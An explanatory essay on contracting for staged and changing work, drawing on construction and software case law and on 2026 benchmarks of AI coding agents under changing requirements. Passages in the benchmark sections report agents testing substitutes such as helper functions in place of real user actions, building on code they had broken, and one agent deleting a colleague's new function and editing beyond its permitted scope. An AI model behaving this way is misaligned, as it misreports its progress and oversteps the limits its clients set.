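| Cancelling and moving appointments | 14 |
| Doctors' diaries | 12 |
| Text-message reminders | 8 |
| Photo pages of the doctors | 6 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Before the sprint starts, the clinic decides that patients must be able to book in Spanish. The new pages will take 11 days, and the team needs another three to rework the booking page it finished in the last sprint. To free those 14 days, the clinic drops the reminders and the photo pages. The price stays at $32,000. If the clinic had kept all the items and paid for the extra 14 days at the same daily rate, it would have owed another $11,200.

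The three days of rework are adaptation cost. If the clinic compared only the new pages with the items it dropped, it would overfill the sprint by three days. The swap also postpones some of the cost, because the reminders will take $6,400 of a later sprint if the clinic still wants them.

The two sides may still argue about the size of a change, though no longer about its price. The developers make the estimates, and although their pay doesn't depend on them, a high estimate leaves them less work to do in a two-week sprint. The TechFAR handbook suggests recording how long work takes compared with the contractor's estimates, which should reveal habitual padding after a few sprints.

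### Fixed price against time and materials

George Mason's playbook supports flexible contracts with the example of Dell and FedEx. Their contract for repairing returned computers contained over 100 pages of duties. FedEx met its literal terms for nearly a decade, but neither company was happy. Two years after they switched to a contract based on shared goals and a process for managing the relationship, costs had fallen by 42% and scrap by 67%. This is one success story, chosen by people who favour the approach, and other changes at the two companies may have contributed to the results.

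Larger studies mostly compare fixed prices with time and materials, which is how clients usually pay for work they haven't fully specified. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal et al., 2003) examined 93 projects by a leading Indian software firm. Uncertain requirements, team size and a shortage of staff helped explain which form of payment the parties chose, and the form affected the firm's profit. According to *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, earlier research had found that such firms earn more on average from time and materials. This may be because clients pay extra for the freedom to change their minds, or because contractors lose money on fixed prices when they misjudge the work, and profit figures alone don't show which.

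*The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* argues that fixed-price projects produce better software because contractors have the most to lose on these projects and so staff them with better-trained people. This contradicts the common worry that a contractor on a fixed price will cut corners. An AI vendor paid per completed task might likewise choose a stronger model if that model failed less often.

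In *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, Gopal and Koka (2009) studied 105 projects by one Indian contractor. Trust and flexibility beyond the contract raised the contractor's profit only under a fixed price, and raised quality only under time and materials. In each case, the side bearing more of the risk benefited. When an AI agent is priced by usage, that side is the client.

Buyers often have more than these two forms to choose from. *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) analysed 270 contracts that a large European bank signed between 2000 and 2003 and sorted them into five types.

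| Type of contract | Share of contracts | Average price | Contractor's earlier work for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no changes allowed | 16% | $170,000 | $0.4 million |
| Fixed price with a change procedure | 51% | $284,000 | $4.6 million |
| Part fixed price, part time and materials | 12% | $632,000 | $5.8 million |
| Time and materials with a ceiling | 5% | $321,000 | $3.7 million |
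| Time and materials without a ceiling | 16% | $324,000 | $7.1 million |

The bank used stricter terms with contractors it knew less well. Contractors on fixed prices with no changes allowed had done less than a tenth as much earlier work for the bank as those on ordinary fixed prices. Contractors with a ceiling had done about half as much as those without one, although the average prices were almost the same. The pattern held when Fink and colleagues controlled for contractor size, contractor age and contract length. They didn't measure how the projects turned out, so the bank may have been too strict with newcomers or too trusting of old partners.

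The flexible forms also save work before signing. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* (Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink, 2016) examined 210 software contracts from a large European bank. It found that uncertainty about the project influenced how extensive the contract was, but that a preference for time and materials cancelled this effect. Under a fixed price, the client has to settle the specification before the contractor can quote a price, and pays for that work even if the specification later changes.

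Staged work doesn't always go better. *Agile Software Development Practices and Success in Outsourced Projects* reports a survey of clients and developers in 60 projects. Joint decisions and frequent merging of new code were associated with success, but continuous analysis, which presumably means working out the requirements during the project, was associated with failure. This may be because troubled projects need more analysis. Still, the result is a warning to clients against using stages to put off decisions indefinitely.

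### The open total

A client who buys one stage at a time doesn't know what the whole project will cost, which makes it hard for a manager to request an annual budget. Ten sprints at $32,000 each come to $320,000, but the clinic may find after the tenth that it needs four more.

Buyers usually limit an uncertain total with a ceiling and a right to stop after each stage. In Fink and colleagues' study of a bank's contracts, only 14 of the 57 pure time-and-materials contracts had a ceiling. Those without one also had the fewest intermediate deliverables tied to payments, an average of 0.56 compared with 2.58 for ordinary fixed-price contracts. The bank therefore had the fewest natural points to check the work and stop in the contracts whose totals were least certain.

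Some evidence suggests that a right to stop improves the relationship. In a sample of 141 outsourcing contracts, *Contractual Flexibility, Rent Seeking, and Renegotiation Design* found that terms allowing flexibility, and a right to end the contract without giving a reason, were associated with amendments that benefited one side without harming the other. A contractor who knows that the client can leave has less room to overcharge for a change.

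The prospect of more work can have a similar effect. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) summarised research in which IT contracts with an option to extend were more likely to be renewed. Renewal is a weak measure of success, because a client may also renew when leaving would be too expensive. In the theoretical model in *Auctioning IT Contracts with Renegotiable Scope*, a buyer can gain by starting with a fixed price and expecting to renegotiate a larger scope, because the hope of a larger deal gives the contractor a reason to invest. An AI agent won't work harder to win the next stage, although its vendor may want to keep the customer.

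A right to stop is useful only if the client is left with something of value. Early stages should therefore produce usable software, with the code stored in a repository the client controls. George Mason's playbook lists both among the deliverables. Even so, leaving gets harder over time. After eight sprints, only these four developers understand the clinic's website, and they know the clinic depends on them. The US Defense Acquisition University's guidance, *Software Acquisition*, recommends several contracts with separate scopes, partly so that more firms can compete for the smaller pieces.

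### Staged requests to AI agents

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes *FeatureLoop*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents do better when requirements arrive in stages. Its 61 tasks are based on real requests for 34 software projects. In one, a drawing program first gets a menu for adding connected shapes, then connectors that follow a shape when the user drags it, and later a blur effect. Each task has two to eight stages, and 33 of the 61 have only two.

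Twelve models attempted every task in three ways. In the first, the agent received all the requirements at the start and had one session to meet them. In the second, it received the requirements in stages and responded once to each, keeping the same files and conversation throughout. In the third, a simulated user also reported failures, and the agent could make up to two corrections per stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three, and an agent completed a task only if everything worked at the end, including anything that had worked before it started.

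| | Everything at the start | Staged requests | Staged requests and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| Tokens per attempt | 6.9 million | 12.1 million | 17.8 million |
| Tokens per completed task | 17.0 million | 23.4 million | 27.8 million |

All 12 models improved at each step. The best, GPT-6 Astra, went from 59.0% to 68.9% and then 72.1%. But at both steps, each additional completed task took about 46 million extra tokens, compared with an average of 17 million when the agent received everything at the start.

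The result is a little surprising because the agents in the first group had the advantage of a complete and correct specification, which real clients seldom provide. Most clients have to choose between buying work in stages and relying on a specification with gaps, so staging may help them more than the benchmark suggests.

### Staging or extra turns

Staged requests also gave the agents more turns, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of staging from the effect of extra turns. An agent that received the full specification at the start could make any number of tool calls, but nobody told it to continue once it stopped. An agent that received staged requests usually got one turn per stage, which meant two turns in just over half of the tasks and up to eight in the others. Each later turn gave it another chance to notice an earlier mistake. The benchmark lacks a comparison with an agent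 that receives the full specification and then the same number of messages telling it to check its work and continue.

With staged requests, Grok 4.6 used 19% more tokens and GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many, yet both completed 9.8 percentage points more tasks. This is weak evidence that the gain doesn't depend much on the amount of computing. The gain could still come from the extra turns that both models had. Smaller steps probably help somewhat, but the 11-point difference between the first two methods is best treated as the most that staging itself contributes. Staging also hurt some attempts. Of the 732 pairs of attempts, 47 succeeded only with the full specification, while 130 succeeded only with staged requests.

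Attempts that succeeded after a correction are enough to account for all of the second gain. In the group with corrections, 369 attempts succeeded without needing any, close to the 378 successes in the group that never received them, and another 100 succeeded after at least one. However, a correction both reports a failure and gives the agent another turn, so some of these agents might have found the fault if the user had only asked them to look again.

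Of the 733 stages that failed at first and received a report, only 113 (15.4%) passed within two corrections. The first correction fixed 95 of them, and the second fixed 18 of the remaining 638, less than 3%. Each report described at most two problems, so a stage with five faults had little chance of passing. A client who listed all five might get better results.

A few hard tasks also lower the average recovery rate. Nearly half of the failed stages came from nine programming tasks in TypeScript, where agents recovered 4% of the time, compared with 26% on the other tasks.

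Agents also broke things that had worked. Feng and colleagues retested 642 requirements that had passed at an earlier stage, and 73 (11.4%) failed. None of GPT-6 Astra's 57 requirements failed, compared with 13 of Grok 4.6's 46. In one attempt, Grok repaired the first stage of a chat program, introduced an error in the second stage that stopped the program, and kept adding features to the broken program for four more stages.

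The agents often missed such failures in their own checks. In 75.3% of the attempts that ultimately failed, the agent had skipped testing the relevant user actions or had tested a substitute, such as an internal helper function. A client who pays by the stage should therefore rerun every earlier test before accepting a new stage, as the benchmark does.

FeatureLoop's requirements only accumulate, so an agent never has to swap out a half-built feature to make room for another. Its simulated user also follows a plan that AI models drafted and people checked beforehand, whereas a real client might ask for something in stage four that makes the work from stage two pointless.

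### The invoice service in stages

The invoice client could divide its $600 cap into three stages and release the money for each one after seeing the last.

| Stage | Ceiling | What the client has if it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Read the old database and report anything unusual | $50 | A list of odd records, with nothing changed |
| Copy the invoices and check them | $300 | A checked copy, with the old service still running |
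| Change the code and test it | $250 | The service on the new database |

The first stage is a discovery phase. This suits AI agents well because they notice more gaps when they can explore the data, as Opus 4.6 did in HiL-Bench. Here the agent would probably have reported the 300 invoices with no currency before copying any of them, and the client might then have remembered that it wanted a second currency.

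The agent has to read most of those records anyway, so suppose the separate stage adds only $20 to the bill. Catching the second currency this early would save up to $40 of rework, so the stage is worthwhile if it has at least a 50% chance of catching it. A 2% chance of preventing the $1,000 labelling mistake would also justify the stage on its own.

Stopping after the second stage is less attractive than it looks in the table. The old service keeps issuing invoices, so the copy is soon out of date, and the client has paid up to $350 for something it can't use. The right to stop is most valuable after the first stage.

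A swap wouldn't help this client either, because fitting the second currency into the original $400 estimate would mean dropping $110 of the remaining $150 of work and leaving the service half moved. Moving a database has few optional parts, whereas a clinic can open its website without photos of the doctors.

A client using AI agents also doesn't need to reserve a team. Clients hire human developers for months because developers expect pay between tasks and take time to learn a project. Switching AI agents between stages adds little more than the cost of having the new one read the files. In FeatureLoop, four models completed 43 tasks each, but together they completed 51 different tasks. Those models all started from the original software and never took over each other's work, so a replacement may do worse with a half-finished stage. Still, when a first correction has failed, trying a different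 model seems more promising than sending the same one a second report.

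## Applying a change to work already under way

Stages give a client set points for changing the plan, but many changes come up between those points. When one does, some of the finished work already depends on the old plan, and somebody has to decide what to keep, repair or throw away.

### Late changes on a building site

The couple's second window meant tearing out plasterboard and rebooking the electrician. On a larger site, the same request would also affect people who have nothing to do with windows. If the electrician can't return until Thursday, the plasterer due on Wednesday has no wall to finish. The builder can send the plasterer to another floor, but then the painter due to work there has to wait or share the room.

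The Construction Industry Institute's *The Effects of Change on Labor Productivity* (1994) found that crews working on changes were about 70% as efficient as normal, so work that normally takes 100 hours took them about 143. The worst disruptions were missing materials or information and having to work out of sequence, which reduced a day's efficiency by 26% to 47%. According to the study, a change does harm only by disrupting work. If the change is in the plans before the crew gets the job, the loss is probably minimal. If the crew learns of it on site, they have to stop and either wait or go elsewhere and come back.

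Two later studies also found that, other things being equal, late changes reduced productivity more than early ones. *Impact of Change's Timing on Labor Productivity* (Ibbs, 2005) analysed 162 projects, and *Impact of Change Orders on Labor Efficiency for Mechanical Construction* (Hanna, Russell and colleagues, 1999) analysed 61. Badly planned projects probably have both late changes and slow crews, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

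Some of the loss falls on unchanged work. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor lists several causes, including overstretched supervisors, several trades crowded into one space, and crews losing the rhythm of a repeated job. Change orders usually cover only the direct effects of a change. *Timing and Severity of Cumulative Impact of Changes on Labor Productivity* (2023) points out that the combined effect of many changes is hard to predict, so a price agreed in advance seldom captures it.

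Contractors who claim for such losses afterwards have to show how fast the work would have gone without the changes. According to *Project-Specific Loss of Productivity Analysis Methodologies* (Ibbs and Stynchcomb, 2021), courts prefer the "measured mile" method, which compares a disrupted part of a project with a less disrupted part of the same project. Suppose electricians need 0.1 hours per foot of conduit on a quiet floor, but take 98 hours to install 700 feet on a floor where the plans kept changing. At the quiet floor's rate they would have needed 70 hours, so they claim for the extra 28. The method doesn't rely on the contractor's own estimate, which may have been too low from the start, but it requires the two floors to be reasonably similar.

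### Four kinds of action

When a change arrives, an AI agent may already have sent messages or altered records that other people rely on. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes according to what it takes to reverse them.

| Class | Effect on the world | Example | Cost if a change conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading the old database | Nothing to undo |
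| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Creating a table | Undoing it |
| Compensable | The agent can't undo it, but can make the result acceptable | Emailing customers | Sending a correction |
| Irreversible | The agent can neither undo it nor make up for it | Deleting the only copy of a record | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

("Idempotent" usually describes an action that has no further effect when repeated. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that don't change the world at all.)

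An action's class also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a record is reversible while a backup exists. A new table is easy to remove until another program starts writing to it.

Suppose an agent has taken n actions when a change arrives, and it goes back to the point just after action k. The paper defines the cost of this as

adaptation cost = C_comp + C_waste

where C_comp is the cost of undoing or compensating for actions k + 1 to n, and C_waste is what the agent originally spent on them. This is narrower than adaptation cost on a building site, since it leaves out negotiation and waiting.

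Once an agent has sent an email, no planning skill can remove the burden of a correction. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are, and that the remedies are better tools and a better order of work, such as saving emails for the end.

### Going back to just before the conflict

The paper proposes a simple rule for the losses an agent can avoid. The agent reads its log from the beginning to find the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revised task. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, then plans the rest of the task from that point. A language model judges whether each action conflicts.

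A short proof shows that stopping here minimizes the work undone and discarded. If the earliest conflict is action i, going back to any point after i leaves the conflict in place, so k can be at most i − 1. Going back further than i − 1 means undoing and discarding more, so the best choice is k = i − 1. The proof assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can make the earlier work incompatible with the new task.

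The invoice service illustrates the rule. Under the brief, the agent may not send anything to customers, but suppose the client had approved one email to them about the move. The agent has spent $250 on ten actions when the client asks for invoices in euros as well as dollars.

| | Action | Class | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the old database's structure | Idempotent | $10 |
| 2 | Read the service's code | Idempotent | $20 |
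| 3 | Create tables designed for one currency | Reversible | $15 |
| 4 | Copy the first batch of invoices | Reversible | $70 |
| 5 | Check the first batch | Idempotent | $25 |
| 6 | Look up customers' email addresses | Idempotent | $5 |
| 7 | Tell customers that invoices will stay in dollars | Compensable | $5 |
| 8 | Copy the second batch | Reversible | $65 |
| 9 | Check the second batch | Idempotent | $25 |
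| 10 | Add an index for finding invoices by date | Reversible | $10 |

The tables from action 3 also conflict with the new request, but the rule skips them because they are reversible. The agent can add a currency field later if it notices that one is needed. The email is the first conflict that counts, so the agent goes back to the end of action 6. It removes the index, deletes the second batch and sends customers a correction.

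Deleting the second batch is wasteful. Both batches need the same repair, but the rule keeps the first and deletes the second only because an email went out between them. The index has nothing to do with currencies, so there is no reason to delete it either.

The proof is still correct because it compares only rollbacks to a single point, which undo every action after that point. It doesn't cover keeping actions 8 to 10 and correcting only what the change affects. Suppose that undoing actions 8 and 10 costs $5, undoing everything costs $10 and the correction costs $5.

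| | Discarded work | Undoing and correcting | Adaptation cost | Forecast for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | $250 | $15 | $265 | $730 |
| Return to the end of action 6 | $105 | $10 | $115 | $600 |
| Keep both batches and repair them | $5 | $5 | $10 | $515 |

The forecasts start from the $510 for the move and the second currency, add the cost of repeating the discarded work, and subtract any of the $40 of rework that becomes unnecessary because the agent copies those invoices again. Following the rule would use the entire cap, and a restart would go well past it.

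Selective repair saves work only if the agent knows which later actions depended on the conflicting one. Those dependencies are obvious here, but they may not be in a log of 400 actions, and missing one would leave a mistake in the finished work. Going back to a single point discards more good work but is harder to get wrong.

### A test of the rollback rule

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each of seven methods. The agent used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report. In one task, it had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decided on an outdoor barbecue instead. A second copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5.

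| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Followed the rollback rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

A restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the difference in quality could have been due to chance. But the test favoured the rule because the change always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the agent usually had only one action to discard. In a separate simulation without a real model, the rule's waste rose to 2.10 steps when the change came after all such actions, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

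Runs under the rule wasted fewer steps than restarts but used 17% more tokens, perhaps because the agent kept rereading a longer history. A client who pays by the token would have spent less by restarting. The rule is more useful when the steps are slow or expensive, such as copying a large database, or when other people have already started to use the results.

The results also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08), while a restart scored 2.48. An agent has to make a sensible new plan after a rollback, and a weaker model may do that better from a clean start.

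### Saving the requirements with the work

*GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to selective repair. It borrows from Git, which most software teams use to keep a history of their code. Each time the agent finishes responding to the user, GitHarness saves a version containing the current requirements and the work done under them.

When a change arrives, a model reads the saved versions, writes out the full current requirements and picks a version to resume from. If an old version meets the requirements, the system reuses it unchanged. Otherwise, it either copies a compatible version and patches the affected parts or starts over. This helps when a client returns to an abandoned idea, because the matching work is still saved.

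Yang and colleagues turned five existing benchmarks into seven-turn conversations and ran them with two models and three agent programs, for 30 combinations. GitHarness did better than ordinary continuation in all 30 and matched or beat the best competing method in 28. In one set-up for software tasks, it solved 74% of them, compared with 67% for an agent that continued and 68% for one that restarted after each change. It also used about 74% fewer tokens than continuing.

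Choosing the right version to resume from seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers forced the system to use the latest version, its success rate on the software tasks fell from 74% to 44%. But ordinary continuation succeeded 67% of the time, so forcing the choice probably broke something else as well.

GitHarness saves a version only when the agent finishes a turn, so it would be little help to the invoice client in the middle of the first request. If the client had divided the job into stages, the agent could patch a saved copy of the invoices, adding currencies to all of them without copying any again. The agent would still have to send a correction, because a saved version can't undo the email.

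Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still change unaffected work after a compatible version is restored. They leave it to future research to track in finer detail which work depends on which requirement. Selective repair needs the same information in the ten-action example.

### The same task with and without a change

Agents often fail at tasks that never change, so a failure after a change doesn't prove that the change caused it. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, therefore runs each task twice from the same point. The agent works normally for a while, and then the software saves the agent's files and history. One copy continues with the original task, while the task changes for the other. This is a better comparison than a measured mile because both runs start from an identical state, although chance can still make them diverge.

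The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, and introduces the change at nine different points. All 17 systems did worse after a change. These six systems cover most of the range.

| System | Success without a change | Success with a change | Success in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% |
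| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.71% | 4.12% | 2.10% |

The last column also includes tasks that the agent had correctly finished before the change was due.

Only three of the 12 kinds of change are change orders, involving what the client wants: a newly disclosed requirement, a correction and a revised goal. Seven others affect the code or its surroundings, as when a colleague edits the same file, and two concern misleading evidence. GPT-6 Astra did far better with changes in FeatureLoop, where the client only added requirements and the code did not otherwise change.

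For two kinds of change, no system ever succeeded in both runs. In one, a tool or login changed partway through, and the agent's earlier way of using it stopped working. In the other, evidence such as a test result described an older state of the code, and the agent had to obtain new evidence. These zeros partly reflect how hard the tasks were even without a change. In all four cases that Huang and colleagues published in detail, two of each kind, GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the run without a change.

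### What counted as success

A run succeeded only if it passed every applicable check, and runs with a change had additional checks. For instance, the agent had to look at the current state after the change and before its next edit, and again after its last edit. An agent that passed each of eight independent checks 90% of the time would pass all eight only 43% of the time. So the fall from 67% to 25% does not mean that GPT-6 Astra's code stopped working in nearly two thirds of the cases where it had worked before.

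Some checks caught damage that a client would care about. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in Django, a popular program for building websites, when a colleague added a new function. The agent used the function and later deleted it. All 39 original tests still passed because they were not written to check the new function.

Other failures look more like breaches of procedure. In a case involving scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the agent's work passed the original task checks, but the agent had edited the code without rechecking the latest evidence and had changed more than it was allowed to. The missing check matters only if the evidence had changed in the meantime, so a client might well accept the work after rereading it.

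The strongest systems did worse when the change came late. GPT-6 Astra's rate of success in both runs was 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three of the nine points than at one of the first three. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 15 percentage points lower. Some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, though their success rates were low to begin with. The pattern among the strong systems resembles the one on building sites, but the cause is unclear because a late change also gives the agent a longer history to deal with.

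Huang and colleagues tried to help five of the systems by telling the agent that something had changed, letting it look again at the current state, and then deleting the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised success in both runs by 6 to 9 points, but none of the five got above 17.5%. Deleting the old conversation helped most for four of them. Allowing more than four million tokens after the change made almost no difference, so a client can't solve the problem by raising the token cap.

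The newest systems in the study were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The study didn't include Claude Opus 5.5, any Gemini model, or GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which both came out in November. The current best scores may therefore be higher.

### When the client revises the goal

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a situation closer to a client changing their mind. In its 181 tasks, an agent uses websites while the user revises the request. A user might ask for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, then rule out overnight flights, and later accept one if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing the first search results, so that faster and slower agents get it at a comparable point.

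Of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest rate of meeting every requirement, at 28.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest rate, at 43.1%. The DeepSeek model also judged the results, so its lead may not be real.

The revisions may not be the main reason for these low rates. For 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, Zhang and colleagues also gave agents all the requirements at the start. Across all the models, scores were higher when the requirements arrived gradually in 32% of cases, lower in 28% and the same in 40%. Revisions that replace an earlier requirement could still do more harm, but the comparison didn't include any.

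An agent's first reaction to a revision was a poor predictor of the result. The agents' next few steps fitted the new request about two thirds of the time. When Claude Opus 5.5 reacted appropriately, it met 68% of the revised requirements, compared with 63% when it did not. A client who sees an agent respond sensibly to a change still has to check the finished work.

Zhang and colleagues also tested different ways of handling a revision, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a subset of the tasks. The score is the average share of requirements met.

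| After each revision | Score | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the original messages | 0.647 | 50.3 | 807,000 |
| Rewrite all the instructions as one text | 0.718 | 44.9 | 659,000 |
| Delete the conversation | 0.648 | 53.6 | 667,000 |
| Delete the conversation and rewrite the instructions | 0.663 | 52.8 | 673,000 |
| Delete the conversation and reset the browser | 0.586 | 59.7 | 692,000 |
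| Do all three | 0.525 | 61.5 | 844,000 |

Rewriting the instructions gave the best score and used the fewest tokens. Resetting the browser discarded pages that the agent then had to find again. The results come from one model and have no margin of error, so the 0.07 gain from rewriting could partly be luck. But it makes sense that an agent works better from one current text than from several messages that partly cancel each other.

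Deleting the conversation did not change the score here, although it helped in SWE-Shift, possibly because a browser agent can see the current page, whereas a coding agent may rely on its memory of files that have since changed. In SWE-Shift the agent had also just received a view of the current state, so it needed the old conversation less.

### One consolidated text

A contract amendment usually lists only the changes, such as a deleted phrase in clause 3 or a new date in clause 7. After five amendments, a reader needs six documents to work out what the contract requires. The parties may then sign an "amended and restated" agreement, which sets out the whole current contract and replaces the earlier text. US federal agencies and contractors often keep a "conformed" copy for the same purpose, though the signed amendments generally still govern if the copy is wrong.

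Without a single updated brief, the invoice agent would have to combine a brief that forbids extra currencies, a message asking for one, and a later reply about payment records. A new brief could replace all three. Items 2, 6 and 9 would stay the same, and the others would read as follows.

- **1. Objective.** Move the invoice service to the new database and let it issue invoices in dollars or euros. Change nothing else that customers receive.
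- **3. Exclusions.** No other new features, such as a third currency, new layouts or tax rules. No changes to other programs.
- **4. Assumptions.** Every invoice is in dollars or euros. The payment records show which currency applies to the 300 invoices that have none. No other program writes to the old database. If any of this proves false, stop and ask.
- **5. Authority.** You may read the old database and the payment records, write to the new database and edit the invoice service's code. Send customers the approved correction once, and nothing else. Do not alter the old database.
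- **7. Schedule and spending.** Keep both batches already copied and add the currencies to them. Finish copying and report before you change the code. The forecast is $515. Report as soon as you expect to exceed it, and do not begin a step that could take spending past $600.
- **8. Acceptance criteria.** Every record matches the old one, apart from currencies added from the payment records. The existing tests pass, except those that require a single currency. The test invoices come out correctly in both currencies.

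The agent can draft this text, but the client should compare it with the old brief before approving it, because a rewrite can lose a term that nobody meant to change. If the rewrite left "do not alter the old database" out of item 5, the agent would have no reason to think it still applied. The client should also keep the old brief and the messages as a record of why the agent copied the first invoices without a currency.

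## Acceptance, rejection and correction of finished work

The invoice agent will eventually report that it has finished the work in the rewritten brief. In construction and software, such a report from a contractor only starts the acceptance procedure. The final payment and the warranty depend on the client accepting the work, so the contract should set out how the client does that and how long the client has to do it.

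### From delivery to warranty

Suppose a dentist buys a booking website for $60,000, with the last $6,000 due on acceptance. The contractor installs the site on a test server and gives written notice of delivery, which starts a test period of ten working days. The dentist runs the tests listed in the contract and finds that two patients can book the same appointment.

The dentist then rejects the site in writing, names the criterion it failed and explains how to reproduce the fault. A contractor can't tell what to fix from "it feels wrong". Having to cite a criterion also stops the client from using a rejection to get a feature they forgot to order.

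The contractor gets another ten working days to correct the fault. The dentist repeats all the tests, including those the site had passed, because the repair may have broken something else. If everything passes, the dentist accepts the site in writing and pays the $6,000. During a warranty period of perhaps 90 days, the contractor then repairs, free of charge, any faults the tests missed. Contracts often allow two or three rounds of correction before the client may pay a lower price, hire somebody else to finish the job or end the contract.

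A client can weaken a good case by skipping a step the contract requires. In *Digitech v. TransCare* (2011), a software dispute, the agreement required notice of a fault and time to repair it. Bennett Jones' *Case Study A Reminder of Five Important Software Licensing Best Practices* uses the case to advise customers to follow such steps exactly. A contractor who keeps failing acceptance tests can lose even a long contract. In *Resource Recovery Solutions (Derbyshire) Ltd v Derbyshire County Council*, a waste-treatment agreement due to run from 2009 to 2042 lawfully ended early because the new plant had not passed its acceptance tests by the final date.

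### Finished enough to use

Few buildings are finished when people move in, so the AIA's general conditions define substantial completion as the point when the client can use the building for its intended purpose. The contractor lists the remaining defects, and the architect inspects the work and sets a deadline for fixing them. Warranties normally start at substantial completion.

The client's main protection is money held back from earlier payments, often 5% or 10%. If the couple with the garage had held back 10% of their $32,400, they could move in with a window that doesn't lock and still hold $3,240. That is a lot to withhold over a $150 repair. Some contracts release most of the money at substantial completion and keep one and a half times the estimated cost of the work on the list, which here would be $225. The extra half helps pay for another builder if the first one doesn't return.

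The invoice client may face a similar choice. The agent is supposed to find the missing currencies in the payment records, but unpaid invoices have no payment record. If 12 of the 300 invoices are unpaid, an assumption in the brief is false and the agent has to report it. The client could reasonably start using the new service while somebody asks the 12 customers which currency applies.

The client can't hold back payment if the vendor charges by usage, because the client pays for the work as the agent does it. The client can still reserve part of the budget for the list. The forecast of $515 leaves $85 under the cap, and the client could set aside $30 of that for the last 12 invoices.

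### When the client says nothing

Many software contracts treat a deliverable as accepted if the client neither accepts nor rejects it within the test period, and often also if the client starts using it in daily business. Without such terms, a client could run a business on the software for a year and still refuse the final payment by saying that testing had not finished. But under these terms, a client who is merely slow may lose the right to reject bad work and have only the warranty to rely on.

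US federal contracts have a milder rule. If an agency hasn't responded seven days after delivery, the standard payment clause treats the work as accepted, but only to calculate interest on a late payment. The agency can still reject the work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a form of deemed acceptance for AI agents. The worker pays a deposit before starting, and the work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The client's deposit discourages frivolous challenges, but it would also discourage a client who suspects a fault but can't yet prove it.

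The federal rule is the better model for most people who use AI agents. The client's silence could reasonably make the vendor's bill due, but, as with an unanswered notice, the agent shouldn't take it as permission to switch customers over to the new service.

### The wrong brand of pipe

In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had put up a country house in New York for about $77,000. The contract required wrought-iron pipe made by Reading, but the builder mistakenly used pipe of the same quality from other makers. The client had been living in the house for months before he found out. Replacing the pipe would have meant demolishing large parts of the finished walls. The builder refused, and the client withheld the last payment of nearly $3,500.

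New York's highest court ruled for the builder, four to three. It held that a builder who has substantially performed the contract can collect the price minus an allowance for the defect. The allowance is normally the cost of fixing the defect, but if that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, the allowance is the loss in the building's value, which here was close to nothing. The ruling protects builders who make honest mistakes, and one who had switched brands on purpose might well have lost. The dissenting judges thought the client was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reasons for wanting it.

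Buyers of goods have a stronger right to reject. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that almost every US state has adopted, a buyer may reject goods that fail to conform to the contract "in any respect". So if the client had bought a truckload of Reading pipe and received another brand, he could have sent it back. The seller can resell that pipe, but the builder can't recover much from pipe inside a client's walls.

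The buyer's right to reject goods has limits. The seller can often replace them if there is still time, and a buyer who doesn't state the defect may lose the right to rely on it. When goods arrive in instalments, a buyer can reject an instalment only for a defect that substantially reduces its value. US courts have treated custom software sometimes as goods and sometimes as services, so it is safer for the contract to set its own standard for acceptance.

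The strict standard seems the better default for an AI agent's work. The court wanted to spare the builder a large loss and avoid tearing down good walls, but an AI agent has no payment to lose, and its code usually costs little to replace. The exceptions are defects that would cost more to fix than the fix is worth. If the agent had copied the invoices in the wrong order, and nobody needed them in order, the client would be foolish to spend another $135 to copy both batches again.

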